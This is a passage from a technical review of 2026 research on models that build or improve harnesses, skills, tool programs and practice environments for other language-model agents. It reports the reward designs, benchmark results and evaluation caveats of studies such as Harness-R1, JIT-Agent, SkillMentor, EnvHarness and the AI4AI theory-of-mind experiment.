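Harness-R1 rewards the builder for performance on the same ten tasks whose failures it has just read. A patch that helps only on those tasks gets the same reward as one that would also help on many others. Shao and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding performance on unseen tasks to the reward.

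The main test works the same way. In its published examples, the builder reads failures on ten test tasks, and the target then repeats those ten. The 53.6% is therefore the score on a second attempt, after the first has been graded. That suits a company that replays failed jobs, but an agent doing new work often has no one to say which attempts failed. It also affects the comparison with Reflection, a method in which the target writes notes on a failed attempt and tries again. Reflection reached 55.8%, but Shao and colleagues leave it out of the ranking because it uses two attempts and counts a success in either. Harness-R1 also needs a first attempt, although it counts only the rerun.

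A separate experiment tested directly whether the builder's patches work on new tasks. The builder saw ten failures from each environment and wrote one patch for each, and the target used these patches on the other 1,270 tasks. Over three repetitions with different failures, success rose by an average of 8.9 points (standard deviation 1.5). Under the same conditions, patches by Qwen3.5-397B lowered success by 4.3 points, and those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro made no clear difference. The trained builder's patches therefore improve success on tasks it has not seen, at least in the environments it trained on.

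A trained builder can also improve models that were not used in its training. Shao and colleagues tested the builder on twenty other models, and it wrote patches for each one based on that model's failures. Every model improved, with gains ranging from 1.0 points (Qwen2.5-72B) to 12.3 (Qwen3-4B) and averaging 7.1. Patches did not help in every case, though. Two models with a billion weights each never completed a WebShop task, with or without a patch.

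### A patch for every task

The builder in *Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reads the description of a new task and adjusts the harness before the target starts, so it doesn't need a first attempt to work from. It starts every task from the same harness, the winner of a full Meta-Harness search that the researchers run beforehand.

The archive left over from the search is also used to write a "playbook" of strategies, the conditions in which they help, and mistakes to avoid. For each training task that some harnesses solved and others did not, a program picks a harness that solved it and a very different one that failed, and extracts the difference in their code. A strong model then explains why that difference mattered, and a final model call merges the explanations into the playbook. The playbook for Terminal-Bench 2.1, an updated version of the command-line benchmark,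 has six strategies and nine mistakes to avoid.

The builder, again a 9B model trained with GRPO, gets the task, the code of the common harness and the playbook, and writes one patch. If the patch doesn't apply, the target uses the common harness unchanged. On coding tasks the reward is $1 - s/(2L)$ for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, where $s$ is the number of steps the target took and $L$ is the limit of 40. A task solved in 10 steps earns 0.875 and one solved in 40 earns 0.5, so the builder learns to help the target solve more tasks and use fewer steps.

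On 50 test bugs from 25 Python projects, the patches raised the pass rate with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target from 50.7% with the common harness to 64.0%. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the pass rate rose from 70.7% to 88.0%, and the average run fell from 23.1 steps to 8.7. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Gemini improved from 38.4% to 54.4%, but Haiku's gain, from 56.7% to 59.3%, was within the noise between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the patches raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 50.5% to 55.5%. The best hand-built harness, which the Meta-Harness search had not beaten, scored 52.3%.

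The patches are often small. For one bug, the builder made a reminder to submit appear from step 6 instead of step 8. For another, it gave the target more steps to understand the code and test its fix. A setting that helps on one task can also hurt on others. In the terminal search, the target had been spending its turns on a chess problem reasoning in prose, and it solved the problem when forced to use a tool on every turn. Applying that rule to every task lowered the overall pass rate by 6.7%. One patch raises the same doubt as HarnessFlow's search through project history. It told the target to compare the project's latest commit with the one before, which would show the target what to undo if the latest commit introduced the bug.

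Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the playbook and the training separately on the 50 bugs, with Haiku as the target. The 9B builder scored 50.0% with the playbook but no training, and 49.3% with training but no playbook. Neither version beat the common harness, but the builder with both scored 64.0%. Untrained Claude Opus 4.6 with the same playbook reached 61.3%. This suggests that much of the useful knowledge is in the search records, and that training teaches a small model to pick the right item from them. With only 50 tasks and one training run for each builder, the small gap between the trained 9B model and Opus is weak evidence that the trained model is better.

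Zhang, Wang and colleagues also ran Harness-R1 on their own test tasks. Averaged over four environments, it scored 46.1%, the Meta-Harness search 50.2% and Turbo Harness 56.1%. One of the four was ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments that Harness-R1's builder had not been trained on. There the target scored 29.7 out of 100 with the released builder and 25.7 with a basic harness. The researchers warn that the systems ran in different software and that Harness-R1 had two attempts per task, so the figures don't isolate the builder's effect. The results do suggest that a full search competes better with a trained builder than a single prompt does.

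### A whole harness on demand

In *JIT-Agent* (short for "just in time"), Zhang, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a complete harness for each task. The 27-billion-weight builder fills in four modules: memory selects the history the target sees, planning sets the next aim, a third module selects which tools to offer, and the action module takes the next step. Because the interface between the modules is fixed, the builder doesn't have to invent a whole program each time. The researchers also rewrote 13 existing harnesses in this form as examples.

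Training has three stages. In the first, the builder imitates harnesses that a stronger model wrote for particular tasks, and then learns to prefer, of two working harnesses, the one that scores higher without costing more or running longer. The second stage teaches repair. The researchers collect harnesses that crashed, along with the error reports, and train the builder on corrections that got them running within two rounds. In the third stage, the builder competes with an archive of earlier harnesses. If $r_i$ is the score of a new harness and $b$ that of the best earlier one retrieved for the task, its reward is

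$$r_i+\lambda\,\max(r_i-b,\,0)$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a bonus for beating the archive. A new harness also earns credit for saving time and money, but only if it scores at least as well as the old one. A harness enters the archive if it at least matches the best score so far and improves on score, speed or cost.

When a task arrives, the builder can write several harnesses at once and choose one to run. This form of test-time scaling takes little extra compute, since the target still does the task only once. For a request to collect contact cards, clean up the records, build a spreadsheet and email it, the builder wrote a harness that arranges the steps as a graph and sends the email only after the spreadsheet passes a check.

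The JIT-Agent harnesses improved both main targets, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on all nine benchmarks, by an average of 7.7 and 8.8 points respectively over each model's default harness. The margin over five established harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, was smaller. The table gives the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target. The first two benchmarks test web research and the third tests everyday office requests.

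| Benchmark | Default harness | Best established harness | Generated harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 76.2 | 80.4 (NanoBot) | 85.1 |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 70.1 | 78.0 (NanoBot) | 82.0 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 58.4 | 66.9 (Claude Code) | 63.8 |

With a second target, Qwen3.6-Flash, the generated harness was best on two of the three benchmarks, and NanoBot beat it on the third. Its cost per task was the lowest in all six comparisons, on average 36% below that of the cheapest established harness. For a user who already has a good harness, the saving may matter more than the extra accuracy.

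### Training the target along with its harness

In all of these systems, the target's weights stay fixed while something else improves its harness. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) changed both in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs, in two passes over 1,058 tasks, and revised its harness during training. GPT-5.6 Sol read the target's latest runs and proposed new tools and automatic messages. A second model wrote a short hint for each training task, explaining how to approach the repair without naming files or giving code.

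Tang and colleagues used an unusual acceptance gate, which accepted a changed harness only if the pass rate or the "trainable rate" rose and neither fell. The trainable rate is the share of runs that the training can learn from. As with the eight patches in Harness-R1, GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it learns nothing from a task if all four attempts succeed or all four fail. The gate rejected a reminder to review the patch against the task, which raised the pass rate by 2.7% but lowered the trainable rate by 7.0%. If the target had been frozen, there would have been no reason to reject that edit. Like most such gates, this one doesn't test whether a difference is larger than chance.

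Across three sets of real bugs, the finished agent solved an average of 44.9%, compared with 35.3% after the same kind of training with a plain harness and 39.0% with OpenHands, a harness designed by people. Evolving the harness around the untrained model, then training, gave 41.7%. This was probably lower because a target develops new faults as it learns. During the second pass, targets ran about half as many tests per task as at the start, even when they had a testing tool and reminders to use it. In response, the builder made the tool that prepares the final patch run related tests automatically. Tang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these gaps could be due to chance in training.

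### When the harness is taken away

Tang and colleagues then removed parts of the support. Every score above was measured without the hints, so what the target learned from them stayed in its weights. The kind of hint mattered, though. Hints that named the file and gave the exact edit led to more successes during training but a worse model afterwards (32.7%, against 35.3% when trained without hints). The target could skip finding the faulty code during training but had to find it alone at test time.

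Removing the evolved tools and automatic messages lowered scores more, by 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points on the three benchmarks, to 52.8%, 29.6% and 35.0%. A model that had trained with the same type of hints but only ever used the plain harness scored 52.2%, 28.0% and 34.6%. These results are statistically indistinguishable, so training inside the better harness left the model no more capable without it. The training did teach the model to use that harness, which raised its scores by about 2.5 points more than it raised the other model's.

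In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) tried to train a model to do the harness's job rather than build a harness. Their tasks are questions about large code projects, and GPT-5.5 grades each answer out of 100 against a reference answer. They define four levels of harness. The first gives the target only tools, the second adds a record of progress, the third adds a fixed order of work, and the fourth adds a check on the draft answer. A strong model worked through the training questions at every level, and the researchers trained smaller models on recordings of its work.

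Plain fine-tuning on these recordings lowered a 9B model's score. After training on runs with the full harness, it scored 16.5 when it had only tools, compared with 59.9 before training. One explanation is that the recordings show the target looking for more evidence after the harness has rejected its draft, so the model learns to search when prompted but doesn't learn to recognize a weak draft itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on recordings made with tools alone also did poorly under the same conditions (32.5).

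Yang and colleagues therefore cut the recordings into single decisions and added the missing judgement to each, so that the model had to produce that judgement before acting. They then continued training in stages, adding recordings from weaker and weaker harnesses. The table shows the 9B model's scores on SWE-QA, one of the two benchmarks.

| Training of the 9B model | Tools only | + progress record | + order of work | + answer check |
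|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning, full-harness recordings | 16.5 | 60.2 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Decision by decision, full-harness recordings | 72.0 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| The same, then two stages of weaker harnesses | 77.0 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 76.5 |

After the second stage, the model scored slightly higher with tools alone than its starting version had with the full harness, and the choice of harness hardly mattered any more. A third stage, which used recordings made with tools alone, lowered the score a little.

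Most of the improvement came from the new way of writing the recordings. The staged withdrawal added 5 points on this benchmark and 3 on the other, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the later models also had more training, and the results come from a single run of each. On the second benchmark, a model trained on tools-only recordings, decision by decision and without stages, scored 77.5 with tools alone, almost the same as the staged model's 77.7. Staged training raised the tools-only scores of a larger model, with 35 billion weights, by only 0.4 and 1.4 points. On SWE-QA, that model had less to take over from the harness, since before training it already scored higher with tools alone (78.1) than with the full harness (76.2).

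## How do models write tools, skills and environments for others?

Harness annealing trains a model to work without its harness. Other methods instead store what one model has worked out in a separate file that another model can use. The file may hold a program that checks or chooses actions, a written skill, or a modified environment to practise in. It is usually smaller than a whole harness, so a developer can add it to an existing one.

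### Programs that block illegal moves

Games are a simple place to start because the rules settle which moves are legal. In a chess competition that the data-science site Kaggle ran for language models, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write its own protection against such moves for 145 text games, including chess, blackjack and sudoku. Some of the games normally list the available moves, but the researchers removed those lists, so the model had to infer the legal moves from the game's responses.

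The protection consists of two Python functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether it is legal. In each round of the search, the code plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, and a run stops if the code makes an illegal move or crashes. The model then reads up to five failed steps with their error messages and rewrites the code. It revises both functions if the check let an illegal move through, but only the proposing function if the check caught the move.

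The search keeps the versions in a tree and uses Thompson sampling to choose which one to revise next. This method picks each version roughly in proportion to its estimated chance of being the best, so the search mostly revises code that nearly works but still tries other designs. The search ended after 14.5 rounds on average, though chess took 64. In new runs, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games. A check that also rejected some legal moves could get the same score, so whether the target plays better matters more.

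In the main experiment, the target model chooses a move, and if the check rejects it, the harness prompts the model again with a warning. With this harness, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56.3% of matches across 16 two-player games and lost 38.2%. On 16 single-player games, Flash's average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro.

Lou and colleagues then had the code choose every move in the single-player games, without calling the model during play. The search now scored the code on how well it played, giving it 0 for an illegal move and $0.5 + 0.5r$ otherwise, where $r$ is the game's reward between 0 and 1. After an average of 89.4 rounds, the code earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. The code did better on 3 games, GPT-5.2 did better on 5, and they tied on 8. The code costs almost nothing to run, while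 the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640.

The approach's main limit is that the builder depended on immediate feedback from the environment about whether a move was allowed. Each game also needs its own program. The researchers did not try code-only play in two-player games, where a good player has to anticipate an opponent, and they excluded nine games played through free conversation.

### How a builder writes and maintains a skill

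Most work has no rulebook that code can enforce, so it is easier to write down a procedure for the target to follow. A skill is usually a short document that describes the procedure and when to use it. A skill may be based on a failed run, but a lesson from one run can be wrong, too narrow or in conflict with an earlier lesson. The systems below differ mainly in how they test for these faults.

*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) starts with a task that the target model has failed. A teacher model receives the task, the failed run and the correct answer. It works out a run that reaches the answer, finds where the target went wrong, and writes a short patch. One task was to decide whether a team could legally sign two players in turn under the salary rules of American professional basketball. The target answered that both signings were legal because it checked each one separately. But the team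 needed a special exception for the first signing, and using that exception rules out several others for the year. The patch was an instruction to carry the team's salary position and the exceptions it had used forward from one signing to the next. It did not include the verdict, and the system discards any patch that contains the final answer.

The target then retries the task with only the patch to help it. If it fails again, the teacher revises the patch, with a limit of three attempts. This produced a working patch for 88% of the failed tasks.

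Thousands of such patches would be slow to search, so the system merges related ones into broader skills. Two patches with similar wording can give conflicting advice, so similarity only narrows the choice to four existing skills. The system then tests each of them against the new patch by swapping their tasks:

$$C(p,q)=\frac{\rho(p,x_q)+\sum_{x\in W(p)}\rho(q,x)}{1+|W(p)|}$$

Here $p$ is the existing skill, $q$ is the new patch, $x_q$ is the task that $q$ came from, and $W(p)$ is the set of tasks that $p$ covers. The value of $\rho$ is 1 if the target solves the task with the given text ($p$ or $q$) and 0 if it fails. Suppose the old skill covers four tasks. If the target solves the new task with the old skill, and three of the four old tasks with the new patch, the score is $(1+3)/5 = 0.8$.

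If the score is high enough, a model judges whether the two texts rest on the same mechanism and writes a merged version without seeing the original questions or answers. The target replays every task behind the merged skill. If it solves them all, the system adopts the skill. If it solves only some, the system narrows the skill to those tasks and tests it again. If the narrowed skill fails, the library stays unchanged. One legal skill grew this way from two source tasks to five, but three attempts to add a sixth failed.

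These tests made a large difference on 45 basketball questions. The target, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 13 correctly without skills and 32 with the full system. The score fell to 19 when the builder merged patches without the grouping step, and to 22 when the system skipped replaying merged skills. He and Yang don't report how much the results vary between runs, but the drops are large for a set of this size.

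SkillCommit needs a correct answer for every failed task. Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLMENTOR*, avoid this by training a builder with four billion weights, the Mentor, to find the target's weaknesses itself. The Mentor explores an environment and writes eight practice tasks. A stronger model and the target both attempt each one, and the Mentor's reward is the stronger model's lead:

$$r = \max(0,\; s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{target}})$$

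The Mentor gets no reward for a task that both models solve or both fail, so training steers it towards problems that are solvable but too hard for the target. It then writes eight candidate skills for the task with the largest gap between the models, and the target retries the task with each. A skill enters the bank only if it raises the target's score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system later deletes a skill if the target succeeds in fewer than 5% of the tasks for which it retrieved that skill.

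The stronger model scores the attempts here without answers from a person, so its errors in judgement can end up in the skill bank. Changing the judge had only a modest effect. With four different judges, a 4B target model scored 33.8% to 36.1% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, compared with 24.4% without skills.

*EVO-HARNESS* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds skills for agents that see each task only once. After each failure, the target writes a lesson, with the evidence for it and the situation that should trigger it. After each batch of tasks, a builder compares the lessons with the existing skills and decides whether to add, merge, revise or skip each lesson. It keeps general skills separate from those for one type of task. On SWE-bench Lite, the general skills alone raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 63.7% to 66.7%, compared with 67.0% for both kinds together.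 On CL-Bench, a more varied set of reasoning tasks, the specialised skills accounted for most of the gain.

Evo-Harness doesn't rerun a task to test a new skill, so it relies heavily on the feedback it learns from. When the target judged its own runs instead of receiving test results or error messages, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell to 61.7%, below its score with no skills. On CL-Bench, it scored 28.0%, compared with 29.5% with no skills.

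When a new task arrives, these systems compare its description with the descriptions of the stored skills and put the closest matches in the target's prompt. A badly chosen skill takes up space and can mislead the target. A plausible skill can also fail to help. In *SKILLREVISE* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a skill for each of 206 tasks before anyone had run them. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 47 tasks with these first drafts and 55 without skills.

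The system then revises the drafts. After a failed run, it lists the checks that the target failed, the likely fault in the skill, and the checks that passed and must keep passing. GPT-5.5 edits the skill, and the target tries again. In one task, a website's checkout page had to respond within 800 milliseconds, and the first attempt took 916. The revised skill included instructions to find the slow step by measuring, make the smallest fix, and rerun the failing check before the others, and the page then passed. After up to three rounds of revision, Opus solved 100 of the 206 tasks. On one benchmark of 86 tasks, GPT-5.5 as the target solved 31 without skills, 35 with first drafts and 53 with revised ones.

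Those last figures partly measure retries, because the target repeats the same task with feedback from its checker and the system keeps the best version. The feedback clearly mattered too, since the score fell from 53 to 28 without the diagnosis step. When GPT-5.5 could edit freely but the diagnosis, the reruns and the choice of the best version were kept, the score was 52, so the detailed editing rules contributed almost nothing.

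### Using skills made for another model

To test whether skills written for one model help others, Bao and colleagues built a separate skill bank for each of eight target models and gave every bank to all eight. The same kind of Mentor wrote all the banks, so they differ in which target's failures shaped them. The table shows accuracy on AppWorld for the four Qwen3.5 targets.

| Whose failures shaped the skills | 9B target | 4B target | 2B target | 0.6B target |
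|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 30.0% | 24.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% |
| 9B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 24.3% | 17.1% |
| 4B | 40.3% | 35.1% | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 2B | 41.2% | 35.2% | 32.0% | 16.6% |
| 0.6B | 41.3% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 24.3% |

The 9B target does equally well with any of the banks, including the one built for a model less than a tenth of its size. The 0.6B target gains more than 10 points from its own bank and at most 3.5 from the others. The pattern is similar for the four models from other families and on a second benchmark, which tests function calls. Targets also did better with any borrowed bank than with no skills, though sometimes by only about a point.

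Bao and colleagues explain that weak models fail in more ways, so their banks cover more kinds of failure. The Mentor collected 42 skills for the 4B model and 29 for the 9B. The admission test may also matter. A skill entered the bank only if it made its target model succeed, and a 9B model should easily follow instructions that a 0.6B model can follow. A smaller model may fail to follow skills from a bank built for the 9B model. The matrix can't separate these explanations, but both suggest that a developer with several models could collect failures from the weakest and share the resulting skills with the others.

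*SKILLREVISE* tests how well skills transfer from a strong model to others, using 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved with its skills. Four other models attempted the tasks with no skill, with GPT-5.5's finished skill, and with a skill revised using their own runs.

| Target | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Skill revised on the target's own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 of 57 | 33 of 57 | 41 of 57 |
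| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 57 | 27 of 57 | 38 of 57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 of 57 | 19 of 57 | 33 of 57 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 of 57 | 11 of 57 | 26 of 57 |

GPT-5.5's skills helped all four models, though Kimi's gain of three tasks could easily be chance. The skills revised for each model helped more. GPT-5.5 wrote and revised these too, so the difference again comes from whose failures it saw. The comparison isn't quite even, because the right-hand column allows up to three rounds of revision on the same task that the table then counts, while the borrowed skill was already fixed. The choice of tasks, however, favors the borrowed skills, which were already known to work on them for GPT-5.5.

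It is less clear how much the choice of writer matters. He and Yang gave a Qwen3.5-9B target one library written by Qwen3.6-35B and another written by GPT-5.4, the more capable author. Over four tasks, the Qwen library raised accuracy by an average of 26.3 points and the GPT library by 20.8, though both brought the target to 60% on the basketball questions. The Qwen library may have helped more because its author and the target belong to the same model family, but with only one library from each author, the 5.5-point gap could also be chance.

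In Evo-Harness, skills that Claude Sonnet 4.5 collected on one set of bugs raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on another set from 68.8% to 73.4%, which fits the easy transfer from weaker to stronger models. But Sonnet itself did slightly worse with skills. It solved 58.0% of SWE-bench Lite without them, 55.3% with its own and 55.7% with skills evolved by Opus. The drop is seven or eight of 300 tasks, which may be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Wei and colleagues suggest that Sonnet could not reliably apply the guidance. It may also matter that Evo-Harness lacks SkillMentor's rule that a skill must help the target model before it enters the bank.

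### Robot skills that run without a model

A skill written as code may not need a capable model to use it. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, write skills for a simulated two-armed robot. Each skill contains a written description, Python code for the steps of the task, and a module that locates objects in the camera image. The code can use only six basic commands, such as moving an arm to a position or closing a gripper.

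The builder wrote two drafts of each package and could then repair the better one over several sessions, using results from about 45 practice layouts of objects on a table. The researchers then froze the package and tested it on 100 layouts that they sampled after the freeze. To pass, a skill had to succeed on at least 95 of them, at reasonable speed and without triggering a safety stop, for example by knocking an object off the table.

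Seven of 20 attempts passed, covering four of the seven tasks. All six attempts at stacking three bowls failed, as did three more that used a larger set of practice layouts. These nine versions succeeded on 78 to 95 of the 100 layouts, but each caused 3 to 16 safety stops. A successful skill cost $4.29 to $8.22 in model use, or about $55 including failed attempts.

Five of the seven successful skills needed no repair, so for easy tasks the process mainly served to test a good draft. Repair helped on harder tasks. In eight attempts, the researchers compared each repaired version with a new one written from scratch, using layouts that the builder had not seen, and the repaired versions did better on average in all eight. In a further experiment on the bowls, sessions that could edit the previous version but did not receive the results from the practice layouts solved 8.7 more of 45 layouts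 than versions written from scratch. Sessions that also received the results solved only another 1.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting with the earlier code, although this evidence comes from three attempts at one task.

The researchers then ran three of the successful skills on 50 new layouts each. The code, with no model involved, succeeded in 148 of 150 runs. In a second test, the cheap model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read only the written description and decided which steps to call. It succeeded in 147 runs, for less than a tenth of a cent per run. Both tests were in simulation and used skills that had already passed a demanding test.

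The skill that Claude wrote did not clearly transfer to DeepSeek, a model from another company. DeepSeek made only one or two decisions per run, usually by following the standard plan in the description, and the code did just as well without the model. The result shows that the package is complete and that a cheap model doesn't make it perform worse, but not that DeepSeek became better at controlling a robot. Bai and colleagues similarly conclude that the ability is in the package.

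This is a problem for uplift as a measure. In an informal trial with no skill, DeepSeek failed both of its runs with the basic commands. If that held over more runs, its uplift would be close to 100 points, although almost all of the work was done before it started. We could detect this by adding a third score, for the harness running without the target. In the robot experiment, the harness scores 98.7% without the target and 98.0% with DeepSeek. The same check would be useful for any harness that contains a lot of code. In reasoning tests, for example, a builder can write a program that answers questions without calling the target.

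A written skill would score zero without a model, because text does nothing until a model reads it. The SkillMentor matrix therefore measures whether a target model can use a skill's contents, while the robot experiment measures whether a model is needed at all.

### Environments for practice

A builder can also change the world that the target acts in. An environment here means the tasks, the rules that determine what each action does, what the target can see, and the program that checks for success. Building one takes a lot of work, and it stays the same however good the target becomes. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, leave the environment alone and put a layer of code around it. They describe an environment as

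$$E = (S, A, O, T, R, s_0)$$

where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the actions, $O$ the observations, $T$ the rule that gives the next state after an action, $R$ the reward from the success check, and $s_0$ the starting state. Their layer has three kinds of component, which they illustrate with a household task in which an agent must put a clean mug on a desk.

- A Stage changes $s_0$ by taking some actions before the agent starts. It can make the task harder by hiding the mug in a closed drawer, or easier by washing the mug in advance.
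- A Contract changes $A$, $O$ or $T$. It can cut the description of the room to two sentences, remove the command that jumps straight to another place, or refuse to clean a mug that the agent isn't holding.
- A Chain joins two environments into one longer episode. After placing the mug, the agent must also heat a potato and put it on the countertop, and it succeeds only if both checks pass.

The original environment still runs underneath, so its own check decides whether the agent succeeded. This is safer than SkillMentor's approach, in which one model invents the practice tasks and another scores them.

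The builder, EnvRigger, runs the target on a task, looks for recurring mistakes, writes a Stage or a Contract to address them, and runs the target again in the changed environment. It makes the task harder if the target always succeeded before, and supplies some of the missing steps if the target struggled. It rejects or revises versions that are impossible or too easy. The builder and the target are the same model, so none of the improvement comes from a stronger teacher.

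In the main experiments the target's weights are frozen. The target uses the modified environments only for practice, and another program turns its runs into written skills. The target then attempts new tasks in the ordinary environment with those skills in its prompt. The table compares these skills with skills from the same number of unmodified environments.

| Benchmark | No skills | Skills from original environments | Skills from modified environments |
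|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 61.7 | 62.4 | 68.3 |
| WebArena (websites) | 38.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.6 |
| OfficeQA (questions on office documents) | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 46.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 |

The modified environments did better than the original ones on all five benchmarks. On WebArena, SWE-bench Verified and OfficeQA, the advantage is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so the consistent advantage across benchmarks is more persuasive than any one of those three results. The clearest gain was on household tasks of a kind the target had not practised, where success rose from 61.4% to 70.4%.

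Skills from longer episodes of chained software tasks left the success rate almost unchanged, at 49.6%, but cut the average run from 53.6 steps to 42.0. With both sets of skills, the target solved 54.3% of tasks in an average of 43.1 steps. Huang and colleagues paired tasks at random in this experiment because EnvRigger has trouble observing what happens inside joined environments.

A practice environment can closely resemble a harness. In one test, the researchers told the builder that the target submitted bug fixes without running the tests. The builder wrote a Contract that refuses a submission until the tests have run, the same check that Shah and Kathrotia's builder put in its harness. Their check stayed in place during the target's real work, whereas this Contract applies only in practice, and the target keeps only a written skill that advises running the tests before and after a change.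 Targets often don't follow written advice, so a developer might do better to keep this Contract in place for real work too. It would make no sense to keep a Stage that hides the mug, because it makes the task harder and is useful only for practice.

Huang and colleagues also used modified environments for reinforcement learning, which changes the target's weights. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-base with GRPO, one in the original environments and one in the modified ones, and tested both on the same new tasks. On familiar kinds of household task, the copy trained in the modified environments succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the other copy. On unfamiliar kinds it did slightly worse, at 88.8% compared with 89.6%, whereas the frozen target had gained the most on unfamiliar tasks. On a shopping benchmark, it scored 67.4% compared with 66.0%. The researchers don't report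 the spread between training runs, so the two small differences may be noise. The trained model's gain is in its weights, so nobody can delete one bad lesson from it as they could remove a skill from a bank.

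## How much can a strong model's harness help a weaker one?

Skills and practice environments each change one part of what a target model works with. In the AI4AI study, Qian and colleagues let strong models write everything around a weaker one and measured the difference. Their tasks came from four multiple-choice, text-based tests of theory of mind, which ask what a character in a story believes, wants or will do next. The answers in BigToM (1,200 questions) depend on whether a character noticed a change. Hi-ToM (1,200) covers beliefs about other people's beliefs, with up to four levels of nesting. MMToM-QA (600) tests whether a model can identify the goal or belief behind a series of household actions, and MuMA-ToM (900) covers people who help or mislead each other.

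Each builder worked in a coding product (Cursor, Claude Code or Codex) and developed its harness on 195 questions with answers, 5% of the total. The rules forbade internet searches and hard-coded answers. Builders were also instructed to reduce the target's "cognitive load" and warned that every run on the 195 questions would count against them. Eight models served as builders, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort, and each set-up had three attempts. The experiment had 57 runs with GPT-5.4-mini as the target and 15 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

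The four tests contain 3,900 questions in all, and the final evaluation also used 3,900, so the final scores seem to include the 195 questions that the builders had seen. This matters little, because a harness that did two points better on those questions than on the rest would gain only a tenth of a point overall.

### Uplift and the share of the gap closed

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% over the four tests. All 57 harnesses improved on that, by 27.5 points on average. The study's abstract reports a rise in average performance from 49% to 91%, but the 91% is the score of the best single run, averaged over the four tests. The average over all 57 harnesses was 76%.

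Uplift in points doesn't show whether a better harness was possible. For that, Qian and colleagues ran the same target in a harness that people had designed for these tests. If $B$ is the score with the plain prompt, $H$ the score with the human-designed harness and $S$ the score with the built one, then

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{S-B}{H-B}$$

| GPT-5.4-mini with | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
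|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.8% | 0% |
| Built harness, mean of 57 runs | 76.3% | 61% |
| Built harness, best run | 91.2% | 94% |
| Human-designed harness | 93.9% | 100% |

Anthropic uses a similar measure, "performance gap recovered", in research on training a strong model with a weak supervisor. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as a strong model trained on correct answers.

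This share depends on its two end points. The upper one comes from *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026), whose program tracks what each character has seen and therefore believes. *UserHarness* also reports results for several prompts on GPT-5.4-mini without any program. On BigToM, a direct question scored 76.4%, compared with 50.3% for the AI4AI study's plain prompt. A longer prompt, which told the model to list events, observations and beliefs before answering, scored 96.7%. On the other three tests the longer prompt scored 58.9%, 34.0% and 49.4%, close to the AI4AI baseline. It averaged 59.8% over all four tests, so the mean built harness was about 16 points better than a good prompt and 27 points better than a poor one.

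BigToM also raises the average share of the gap closed. The 57 harnesses closed 97% of the gap to the human-designed harness on that test, but only 49% on the other three tests combined. The best run closed 88% on those three.

The choice of builder made a large difference. Harnesses by GPT-5.5 averaged 87.5%, those by Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort 85.6%, and those by Grok 0.1 56.3%. Opus's average rose with each level of effort, from 71.1% to 79.3%, 80.7% and 85.6%. When GPT-5.4-mini built its own harnesses, they averaged 68.1%. The coding product mattered much less, as moving a builder from Cursor to its developer's own coding product added 1.3 points on average, which is within the noise. Other studies have found a weaker link between a builder's ability and the quality of its harness.

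### Where the gain came from

Qian and colleagues read the code of every harness and listed the techniques it used. All 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini had strict answer formats. They specified how the model should state its choice and used code to extract the letter from its reply. Without such code, a correct answer in the wrong form counts as a mistake. In 54 harnesses, a routing step identified the test or question type and sent the question to a suitable prompt or program. In 31, code could answer some questions outright.

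The researchers compared the average scores of harnesses with and without each technique. The largest reliable difference was for code that handles the wording of a question. Some questions ask for the least likely explanation, and a target that overlooks "least" picks the opposite of the right answer. Harnesses with this code averaged 78.2%, compared with 69.3% for the others. Harnesses that pulled the facts of the story into a fixed structure averaged 79.0%, compared with 73.6%. Making the target write out its reasoning had almost no effect (76.5% with it, 75.8% without).

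Good builders choose different techniques from poor ones, so these comparisons can't separate a technique's effect from its builder's skill. They also can't measure the effect of strict formats, because every harness used them. Tests that removed one part of a harness at a time would have answered both questions.

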